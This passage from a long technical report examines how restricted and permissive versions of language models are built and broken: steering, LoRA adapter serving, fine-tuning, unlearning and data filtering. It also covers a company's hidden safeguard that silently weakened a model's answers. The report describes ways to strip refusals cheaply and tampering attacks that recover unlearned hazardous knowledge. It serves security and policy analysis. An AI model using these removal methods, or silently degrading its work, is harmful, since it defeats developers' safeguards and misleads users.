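Such a correction is less certain to help with the random vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel*. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For activations of 4,096 numbers, their typical cosine similarity is about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A random vector therefore contains very little of the refusal direction to remove. If it still weakens refusal, it must do so another way, perhaps through one of the other directions that later research found or by disrupting the model more generally.

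There is some evidence that steering can reduce refusals by disrupting the model generally. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a randomly chosen feature reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe requests, which the researchers interpreted as indiscriminate damage to the model's behaviour. A damaged model may stop refusing without becoming helpful, so the refusal rate alone can exaggerate what a user would gain. The tests by Korznikov and by Li are stronger evidence on this point because both used a judge that distinguished incoherent responses from harmful ones.

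The size of the problem also varies with the method. *SteeringSafety*, a framework for testing steering on several measures of safety, found severe losses in some combinations of model and method but not in others. A company that ships a steered version therefore has to test that version. A classifier that reads only the text would still work, but a probe on the activations might need retraining, since steering changes them.

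### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic listed steering among the methods for Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI development, which covered work such as building the infrastructure that trains large language models. Fable still answered these requests itself, but less effectively, instead of handing them to a fallback model, and users received no notice.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original system card of 9 June, which said the safeguards would work through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The last of these trains a small number of weights, often in an adapter. The revised card of 11 June refers only to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Fable 5 may therefore have used steering when it launched, but neither version of the card confirms it.

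According to the revised card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic also tracked as possible signs of distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs. This suggests that it is hard to make a model worse at one subject without side effects, whichever method Anthropic used.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported complaints from open-model researchers, policy experts and former Anthropic employees. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that the policy would increase the imbalance of power, since Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering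 elsewhere.

Ready made a more practical objection. Ordinary software companies, including his own travel startup, now train small models for search and recommendations. If Fable gave him poor advice about one of them, he could not tell whether Fable had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden safeguard had intervened. He would have reason to doubt the advice even if the safeguard never affected him.

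Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8 or, on the API, return a reason for the refusal. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it launch quickly with few mistaken interventions.

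Anthropic gave up some protection against attackers by making fallbacks visible. An attacker who sees a fallback knows at once that the attempt failed and can reword the request until one gets through. When the model silently gives a weaker answer, the attacker has to test the answer to find out, which raises c, the cost of an attempt in the first section's formula. An attacker who doesn't notice the failure may also stop trying. But with silent fallbacks, honest users, who far outnumber attackers, can't tell whether an answer was weakened either. Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

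Making the safeguard visible did not change who could switch it off. Anthropic's servers applied the original intervention after detecting a relevant request, so a user could avoid it only by evading detection. It resembled the classifiers in the previous section in this way, but a detected request got a weakened answer instead of a different model.

### Who can reach the activations

Users cannot steer a model without access to its activations, however small the internal difference is. People who use Fable through a chat application or Anthropic's API don't have this access. Anthropic can steer the model. For example, when testing Mythos 5, it steered the model against awareness of being graded, which affected how the model communicated in coding tasks.

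A customer of a steering service has more control over the model than a chat user does, even without access to the weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that a customer could combine vectors into one that made models comply with harmful requests about four times as often, on average, as a random vector did. A company that offers steering would therefore need to both limit which vectors customers can apply and separately screen the model's answers.

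People who have downloaded the weights can apply any steering vector or make its effect permanent. Arditi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that doing this to a 70-billion-weight model would cost less than $5 in computing. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model may get a similar result through a small change to its weights, like those stored in adapters.

Chat users still influence the activations, because every input produces different ones. When Arditi and colleagues examined a known jailbreak on a model with 1.8 billion weights, they found that the added text strongly suppressed the refusal direction, and the activations came to resemble those for a harmless request. This was one piece of text on one small model, but it shows how a jailbreak can use words to produce the same internal state as steering. The chat user has to search for the right words, though, and on a product like Fable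 those words also have to get past a classifier.

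## What changes when the versions are swappable adapters?

An adapter stores the difference between two versions of a model as a small file of extra weights. A company can attach it for one customer's request and leave it off for the next, while running both on the same underlying model. Adding a version this way takes few extra resources, but the boundary between versions then depends on ordinary server software attaching the right file every time. The company also has to decide whether the adapter should hold the restriction or the permission, because failing to attach it would lift the restriction in the first design and withhold the permission in the second.

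### The arithmetic of a low-rank adapter

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix of weights W. The low-rank method, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, leaves W alone and writes the change as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, the rank, and keeps it far smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer now computes Wx + BAx. B starts at zero, so a new adapter doesn't change the layer's output until training updates B.

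A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so together they add 131,072, or 0.8% of the original.

At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. A measures how far the input points in one direction, and B adds a fixed pattern in proportion to that measurement. Such an adapter works like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. If A responded to signs of a harmful request and B pushed toward refusal, the model would refuse those requests and treat others as before, which a constant steering vector cannot do. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to new tasks, even when the full rank was 12,288.

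The savings grow with the number of versions. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 GB, and one of Hu's smallest adapters takes up 35 MB. One copy of the model with a hundred adapters needs about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Adapters that change more of the network are larger. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives the usual size as around 1% of the model, or 2 GB each in its example.

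### One backbone, many customers

A company can add BA into W permanently and run the result like any other model. To switch versions, it subtracts BA and adds a different product. But weights merged in this way serve only one version at a time, so a server with a mixture of customers keeps the adapters separate:

1. Each request names the version it wants.
2. The server fetches that version's adapter, if it is not already in memory.
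3. The server groups requests for different versions into one batch and computes Wx for all of them with the shared weights.
4. It adds each request's own BAx, or adds nothing if the request is for the plain backbone.

*S-LoRA* (2023) showed that one machine could serve thousands of adapters in this way. *LoRA Land* (2024) described a public website that offered 25 fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-weight model to thousands of users from a single GPU. The technique is now a standard feature of serving software. SGLang's documentation, for example, shows two inputs in the same batch using different adapters.

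vLLM, another open-source serving program, lists the adapters alongside the backbone as available models. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a caller selects an adapter by name, like any other model. Giving the name does not prove that the caller is allowed to use the adapter, so a company that sells permissive and restricted versions needs something in front of the server to check each caller's permission.

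IBM has published an open-source design for this, which Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues describe in *Secure LLM inference*. A gateway checks the user's login, looks up their role and department, and uses a policy engine to determine which adapters they may use. It then picks the permitted adapter that best fits the question. In their example, an engineer who asks for database code gets an answer from an adapter trained on the company's own software, while a contractor who makes the same request gets general advice from the backbone.

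### What has to work for the boundary to hold

The server must first identify who sent the request. vLLM's *Security* guide explains that the program's API key protects only some of its interfaces. Others, including one that updates the model's weights, accept requests without the key, so the developers advise operators to put a gateway in front of the server to let through only approved kinds of request. NixOS's *vLLM* advisory, rated critical, describes a bug that let callers use even the protected interfaces without the key in every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0.

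The server must then choose the right adapter. Here too, the name doesn't guarantee which weights are used, because an operator can have vLLM replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name. Fixing the version of the main model doesn't guarantee every weight either. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a bug, now fixed, in which a server set to use one revision of a model could load some supporting weights from outside that revision.

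Only trusted staff should be able to load adapters, since anyone who can load one can change how the model behaves. vLLM disables runtime loading by default, and its guide calls the feature "not a secure operation". An adapter from an outside source can also contain hidden harmful behaviour. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) demonstrates this supply-chain risk with invented data.

Finally, the server has to keep each version's cached results separate. Servers save the intermediate results for text they have processed and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. An adapter changes those results, so what the server computed for the permissive version is wrong for the restricted one. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server labels each block of saved results with a hash, a short code calculated from the text, the adapter's ID and an optional secret.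 Two requests share a block only if their codes match. Before version 0.11, vLLM did not guarantee that different inputs would get different codes. It now uses a standard cryptographic hash by default.

Shared caches can also leak information through timing. A reply starts sooner when the opening text is already in the cache, so one customer can test whether another has sent a particular text. vLLM's guide cites research showing that this test can be almost perfectly accurate with openings of just eight tokens. The leak exposes what other customers wrote but does not give anyone a different version of the model. Giving each customer a different secret prevents the leak but reduces cache reuse.

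Some newer systems share cached results between versions on purpose. *Efficient Multi-Adapter Serving via Activated LoRA* (2025) describes adapters that take effect only after a set sequence appears in the text. The cached results from before that point are identical to the backbone's, so every version can reuse them. *LRAgent* splits the cached results into a large part from the backbone, which versions share, and a part specific to each adapter. Both save memory and time, but keeping the versions separate depends on more complicated code than it would if they never shared results.

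There appears to be no public case of a server giving one customer another customer's adapter. This is only mildly reassuring, because the wrong adapter produces a fluent answer and no error message, so a company could make this mistake without noticing. A company that did notice would have little reason to publish it.

### Restriction in the adapter, or permission in the adapter

A company can train an adapter to refuse and attach it to an unrestricted backbone, or it can train the refusals into the backbone and put the permissive behaviour in an adapter for approved customers. When everything works, users may not be able to tell the two designs apart.

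| What goes wrong | Restriction adapter on an unrestricted backbone | Permission adapter on a restricted backbone |
|---|---|---|
| The server attaches no adapter | The user gets the permissive version | The user gets the restricted version |
| A thief takes only the adapter | The thief has no model to attach it to | The thief has no model to attach it to |
| A thief takes only the backbone | The thief has the permissive version | The thief has the restricted version and can try to retrain it |
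| The backbone is public and the adapter leaks | Nothing changes, because the backbone was already permissive | Anyone can run the permissive version |

Putting the restrictions in an adapter is risky because many ordinary faults leave a request with no adapter attached. For example, vLLM lets an operator set one default adapter for requests with images and another for requests with audio. It allows only one adapter per prompt, so it attaches neither when a request contains both. If those adapters held the restrictions, the request would run on the bare backbone. The same limit is a problem when customers bring their own adapters, because a customer's adapter would replace the restriction adapter. The company could avoid this by merging the restriction into the weights before serving them, which amounts to building a restricted backbone.

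With a permission adapter, most faults leave the user with the restricted version, and the company has a much smaller file to keep secret. But a small file is also easier to copy, because 35 MB fits in a couple of emails, while moving hundreds of gigabytes out of a data centre is slow and conspicuous.

How much the permission adapter protects depends on what it contains. As the first section noted, anyone who can train the backbone can easily replace an adapter that adds only a willingness to answer restricted requests. If the adapter contains knowledge that the backbone never learned, withholding the file also keeps that knowledge from users. Publishing several merged versions can reveal more than the company intended, because researchers have reconstructed a backbone from a handful of its fine-tuned versions.

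### Adapters as access control for private data

Research on using adapters for access control mostly covers adapters that hold the restricted knowledge. For example, a hospital may want one model that uses patient records to answer doctors and payroll data to answer the finance office.

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, trained a separate adapter for each group of documents. For each question, a small retrieval model ranks the adapters by relevance, and the system removes those the user may not use. They tested this with four base models of about 7 billion weights each, using text from 21 websites as the groups. They gave each model the first half of a document that one adapter had been trained on and measured how well the model predicted the rest.

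They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Low perplexity suggests that the model has memorized the document.

| Backbone | User with access | User without access | Access, but documents removed from the adapter's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
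| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

Users without access did far worse. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers deleted documents and retrained only the affected adapter. Its figures are lower than those for users without access, so part of the gap probably reflects familiarity with a website's subjects and style rather than memory of particular documents. The researchers measured leakage only by perplexity and did not try to extract the restricted text.

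*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines correct access control. A response is correct if the model produced it using only weights common to everyone and weights trained on data that the user may see. If each adapter trains on one group of data and the server attaches only permitted adapters, every response meets the definition. The proof assumes that users cannot tamper with their credentials, so security still depends on the login and the gateway.

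The definition does not cover information already in the backbone. That is fine for a company's payroll, which no public model has been trained on, but the definition would offer little protection for dangerous biology, because a backbone trained on scientific papers may be able to answer questions about it without any adapter.

An auditor can check a working system by sending the same questions as two users with different permissions and comparing the responses. Jayaraman and colleagues used two scores. The first measures how reliably the auditor can tell which adapter is active, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one adapter per user, this score was at least 0.93 on four of five datasets. On the fifth, where the groups were artificial divisions of similar medical questions, it ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 depending on the model and the test. The second score, the utility gap, is the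 difference in performance between the right adapter and a wrong one.

Problems arose when a user had permission for more than one group. The researchers compared three ways to combine the knowledge: running the adapters together and averaging their effects, merging them into one, and training a new adapter on all the permitted data. The table gives the accuracy gap for users with two groups, on Llama 3.1 8B.

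| Dataset | Averaged at runtime | Merged | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The gaps are smaller because interference between the adapters reduced what authorised users got from their access, not because unauthorised users got more. Training a new adapter for each combination of groups works best but can become expensive. Ten groups have 1,023 possible combinations, though a real organisation would need far fewer. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not scale well past a handful of groups.

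Later work has had mixed results. *PermDoRA* (2026) applied the same kind of audit to a Llama model on three subjects and averaged 0.65 at telling the adapters apart, far closer to guessing. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against dividing up a model's weights at all, on the grounds that privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general ability. That objection applies more to locking parts of an existing backbone than to adding private data in an adapter.

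*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes the design closest to having a permissive and a restricted product. It trains "revealing" adapters on raw data and "defended" adapters on the same data with private details masked or blurred by noise. A gate selects between them for each request. Unauthorised users still get a model adapted to their subject, instead of the plain backbone that IBM's contractor gets.

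### Customers who train their own adapter

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model on them and serves the result, often as an adapter that the customer never downloads. A customer can use this service to train away the refusals that separate the restricted version from the permissive one.

In 2023, training a model to refuse less was cheap. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that harmless training data could weaken refusals, though by less. The same year, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish trained an adapter for under $200 that reduced that model's refusals to around 1% on two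 tests. They worked with downloaded weights, so no provider could inspect the training data.

Providers now screen the examples that customers upload. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that modern moderation systems block earlier methods, but that fine-tuning could still produce versions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that complied with seriously harmful requests. One reason, according to *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), is that a set of examples can teach something harmful even when each one looks innocent by itself. Both results predate the current models, and providers can tighten their screening without announcing it. Still, a company would be unwise to rely on screening alone.

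Screening also does little to stop customers from weakening a model's refusals by accident, because their examples are harmless. The 2026 study of such accidents, described in the first section, also found that the model's activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests after its refusals had weakened. A provider could use that difference to catch harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

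The provider has other defences because it keeps the adapter. It can test each adapter on harmful requests before serving it, limit fine-tuning to verified customers, and delete any adapter that causes trouble. It can also keep running its classifiers, which a customer who trained away the refusals would still have to get past. As with steering, though, a probe on the activations might need retraining.

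### Adding, subtracting and merging

Because an adapter is a set of numbers added to the weights, a developer can also scale it, reverse it or combine it with others. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues explored this in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and called the difference a task vector. Adding the vector to the original model gives it the trained behaviour, and subtracting it reduces that behaviour. When they trained GPT-2 Large on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, its rate of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on its fluency.

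With a low-rank adapter, the task vector for each weight matrix is BA, the product of the adapter's two small matrices. Subtracting the adapter from weights that contain it restores the earlier weights, apart from rounding error. A company can use this to withdraw a version, but so can anyone who has both the merged weights and the adapter. If a company merges a restriction into a model and also publishes the adapter separately, users who have the merged weights can therefore remove the restriction completely.

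Combining adapters is less predictable. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, review many methods that mix adapters so that a model can handle new tasks. Adding two adapters gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, which can have twice the rank of either. If a developer instead adds the thin matrices and then multiplies them, the result is

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

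The last two terms belong to neither adapter, and nobody trained them to do anything useful. Interference can be severe even with more careful methods. When Fleshman and colleagues combined the three most relevant adapters on Gemma 7B, perplexity rose from 3.1 to 1,456, so the model was producing nonsense.

Averaging can also dilute a restriction. The invented model from the previous section refuses when a score in its activations is above 6. Suppose a harmful request scores 3 on the unrestricted backbone, and a restriction adapter adds 5. The total is 8, so the model refuses. If that adapter is averaged with a customer's translation adapter, which has no effect on the score, the combined adapter adds only 2.5. The total is then 5.5, and the model answers. Adding the two adapters at full strength would preserve the refusal, though a different customer adapter could still prevent it by lowering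 the score enough.

Experiments show that merging can damage a model's safety or restore it. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) found that popular merging methods passed on the bad behaviour of a poorly aligned model along with its skills. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria, in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), added a safety vector to models that had lost some of their safeguards in fine-tuning. For models fine-tuned by changing only a small number of weights, the share of harmful responses fell from 18.6% to 5.1%, and the models kept most of their performance on the new task.

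If a company lets customers combine adapters, testing each adapter separately is not enough. Each pair is in effect another version of the model with its own refusal rate, and ten adapters make 45 pairs.

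## Once users hold the weights, how long does a restriction last?

A company that hosts its customers' adapters can test each one, screen conversations and close accounts. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. A restriction on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, lasts only until somebody removes it and shares the result. People can remove a model's refusals almost at once, and they have already published thousands of altered models. Erasing dangerous knowledge after training has not been much harder to undo. Restrictions have lasted far longer in models that never learned the material, though a user can still give them the missing information.

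### What possession changes

As the first section explained, people with the weights can run the model without its classifier and train away its refusals. They can also make as many attempts as they like without the developer seeing any of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work onerous.

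Developers cannot recall a model once users have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. People were soon downloading that model more than three million times a month.

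Sharing lowers the cost per person more than it does for a jailbreak, because one person can alter the model and everyone else can download the result. If the alteration costs $200 and 10,000 people use the altered model, that is two cents per person.

### Thousands of altered copies

The largest recent count of altered language models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The firm searched Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which are easier to run on an ordinary computer.

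The copies make the altered models hard to suppress. One account that had published 936 of them disappeared from the site after the count, but 10a Labs reports that other copies remain elsewhere. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, while at least 1,055 accounts made the altered models themselves, and most of those published only one. Acting against a few large redistributors would thus reduce the supply more than pursuing the many people who alter models.

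Altering a model with the methods described in earlier sections already cost under $200, even for one with 70 billion weights, but it took some technical knowledge until a public tool automated the work in late 2025. Before then, people published about 89 new altered models a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

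10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use altered models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for good or bad ends, and general chatbots were the most common type. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before the automated tool appeared, around the time altered models became easier to install. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more to people building applications than the difficulty of removing refusals.

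These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the search results, no person checked its accuracy, and the firm counted published entries, some of which may contain the same weights. The firm also cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, who profiled 8,608 altered models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so an altered model is not always a helpful-only one. Many altered models are also small. In the 10a Labs count, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights. Removing the refusals from a model of that size helps an attacker much less than getting past the classifiers on Claude Fable would.

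### Erasing knowledge after training

If users can remove refusals easily, a developer might try to remove the knowledge behind the forbidden answers instead. Researchers call this unlearning. The developer trains a finished model to perform badly on one subject while keeping its other abilities.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. They saved eight versions from each method at different points in training and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. To measure each model's remaining knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores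 25%.

The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the model's input text. The other six were tampering attacks: two altered the model's activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three trained it further, one of them using only harmless text.

They rated each method with an unlearning score:

Unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − chance)

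A score of 1 means that the model's accuracy on the dangerous subject fell to 0.25, the level of guessing, and its general ability did not fall. For example, a method called Representation Rerouting reduced accuracy on the dangerous subject from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01. Its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or about 0.96. The table gives the best version from each method.

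| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio accuracy | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
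| Representation Noising | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient Difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Most of the models seem restricted until someone tampers with them. Input attacks barely changed several of the scores, but the best tampering attack brought the scores for seven of the eight methods most of the way back to the original 70%.

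This took very little training. In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and adjusts its weights once. Che and colleagues limited every fine-tuning attack to 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A model could hardly learn the biology from scratch with so few examples, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. TAR resisted the attacks, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

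The experiment is also relevant to hosted models, whose users can attack only through the input. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test with its own attacks, which most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65 models.

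A company could therefore use tampering as a cautious test before it sells a restricted version. If retraining cannot restore a forbidden ability, a jailbreak probably cannot either. The exceptions show that this is not guaranteed. All 65 models also came from the same original, so other models may behave differently.

### Training a model to resist retraining

TAR, the method that held out, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Ordinary unlearning makes a model do badly on a subject now. TAR tries to make it still do badly after an attacker has trained it further. The procedure works like this:

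1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to recover the knowledge.
3. Measure how well the attack worked, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would work less well.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise any loss of general ability.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks, for 750 rounds in all.

The training minimises

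λ₁ · average of L_attack(θ after a simulated attack) + λ₂ · L_general(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. L_attack is high when the simulated attack succeeds, L_general is high when the model has lost general ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each matters.

The choice of L_attack mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors large, it learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, but the attack soon recovered. Rewarding the model for keeping its next-word predictions uncertain worked throughout the attack.

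"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The scores are accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score about 25%.

| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Best rival method, average after attacks | General knowledge, original and with TAR |
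|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR did far better than the other methods but lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. It was also much less effective for refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

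An average over 26 attacks can hide the ones that work, and an attacker needs only one. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the TAR developers' code to rerun three of the original attacks on the biosecurity model. They ran each attack five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The published results fell within the range they found, but the best run of each attack reached more than 60% accuracy, close to the original model's score.

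Someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat an attack as often as they like and keep the best result, which makes success much more likely. If each run has a 30% chance of success (an invented figure), five independent runs have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵).

Small changes to the training software and its settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% when the testers posed the questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when they used the model's usual chat format. The developers then fixed a mistake in their training data, and the next version no longer had this weakness. But it produced nonsense in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It was also more likely to answer harmful requests on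 other subjects.

Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked partly by making the attacker's training unstable in its first steps, which slows an attacker down but leaves the knowledge in the model. They found similar problems with Representation Noising, another method in Che's table, and recommend that developers describe exactly which attacks a defence withstands. They compare this with the ratings given to safes, which are useful because they are narrow. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

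Later tests have not found a much better defence of this kind. *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models and found current defences largely unsuccessful. Casper and colleagues report that the most durable defence outsiders had tested withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that well-known attacks that involve no retraining also defeat such defences. This supports the argument in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* that resisting fine-tuning is only one part of resisting tampering.

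### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

Unlearning leaves knowledge in the model that an attacker can recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the filtering project from the first section, instead kept such knowledge out of the pretraining data. The team trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which came to about 8% of the documents. A second design sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored many of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities.

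The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers from the dangerous area, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still showed substantial resistance at the end. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, which Che's table lists as Representation Rerouting, and reported that filtering improved on such methods by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. That result matters to developers whose honest customers will retrain the model.

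The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or roughly $140 if each costs $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the larger obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good training material on a truly dangerous subject. That would stop most individuals. But once someone has retrained the model, they can publish it like any other altered copy.

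Researchers now dispute how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) took the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model and rewrote its weights in a form that gives exactly the same outputs. After the same attack, the rewritten model scored 42.7% on new questions, compared with 60.0% for the original form and 45.3% for the filtered model. The rewritten model had lost no information, so slow recovery under one attack does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The result applies to particular runs with a limited budget, and it does not show how the filtered models would do against an attacker who adapts to them.

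Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. It seems to work for precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its data. Removing toxic text from the training data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic, perhaps because rudeness takes no special knowledge. Offensive and defensive cybersecurity share so much material that researchers do not know whether filtering could separate them. Filtering also requires the developer to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions. Partly for this reason, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining the knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove.

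*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression during pretraining. The developer filters out documents on the forbidden subject and uses some of them to train the model against learning it. This combination balanced resistance and general ability better than suppression alone. The largest model tested had about 1 billion weights and the forbidden subject was ordinary medicine, so it is too early to know whether the method would work on a leading model.

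### Supplying the missing knowledge

A language model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact appears in the text it is given. Filtering the training data keeps some knowledge out of the model's weights, but it leaves the general ability to read a technical passage and apply it, which any useful model needs.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with 1,000 questions built from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the summaries, but when the prompt included the relevant one, they did well, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupted the model's processing of the subject itself, and filtering and circuit breaking together resisted both this test and several others. But no defence survived an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

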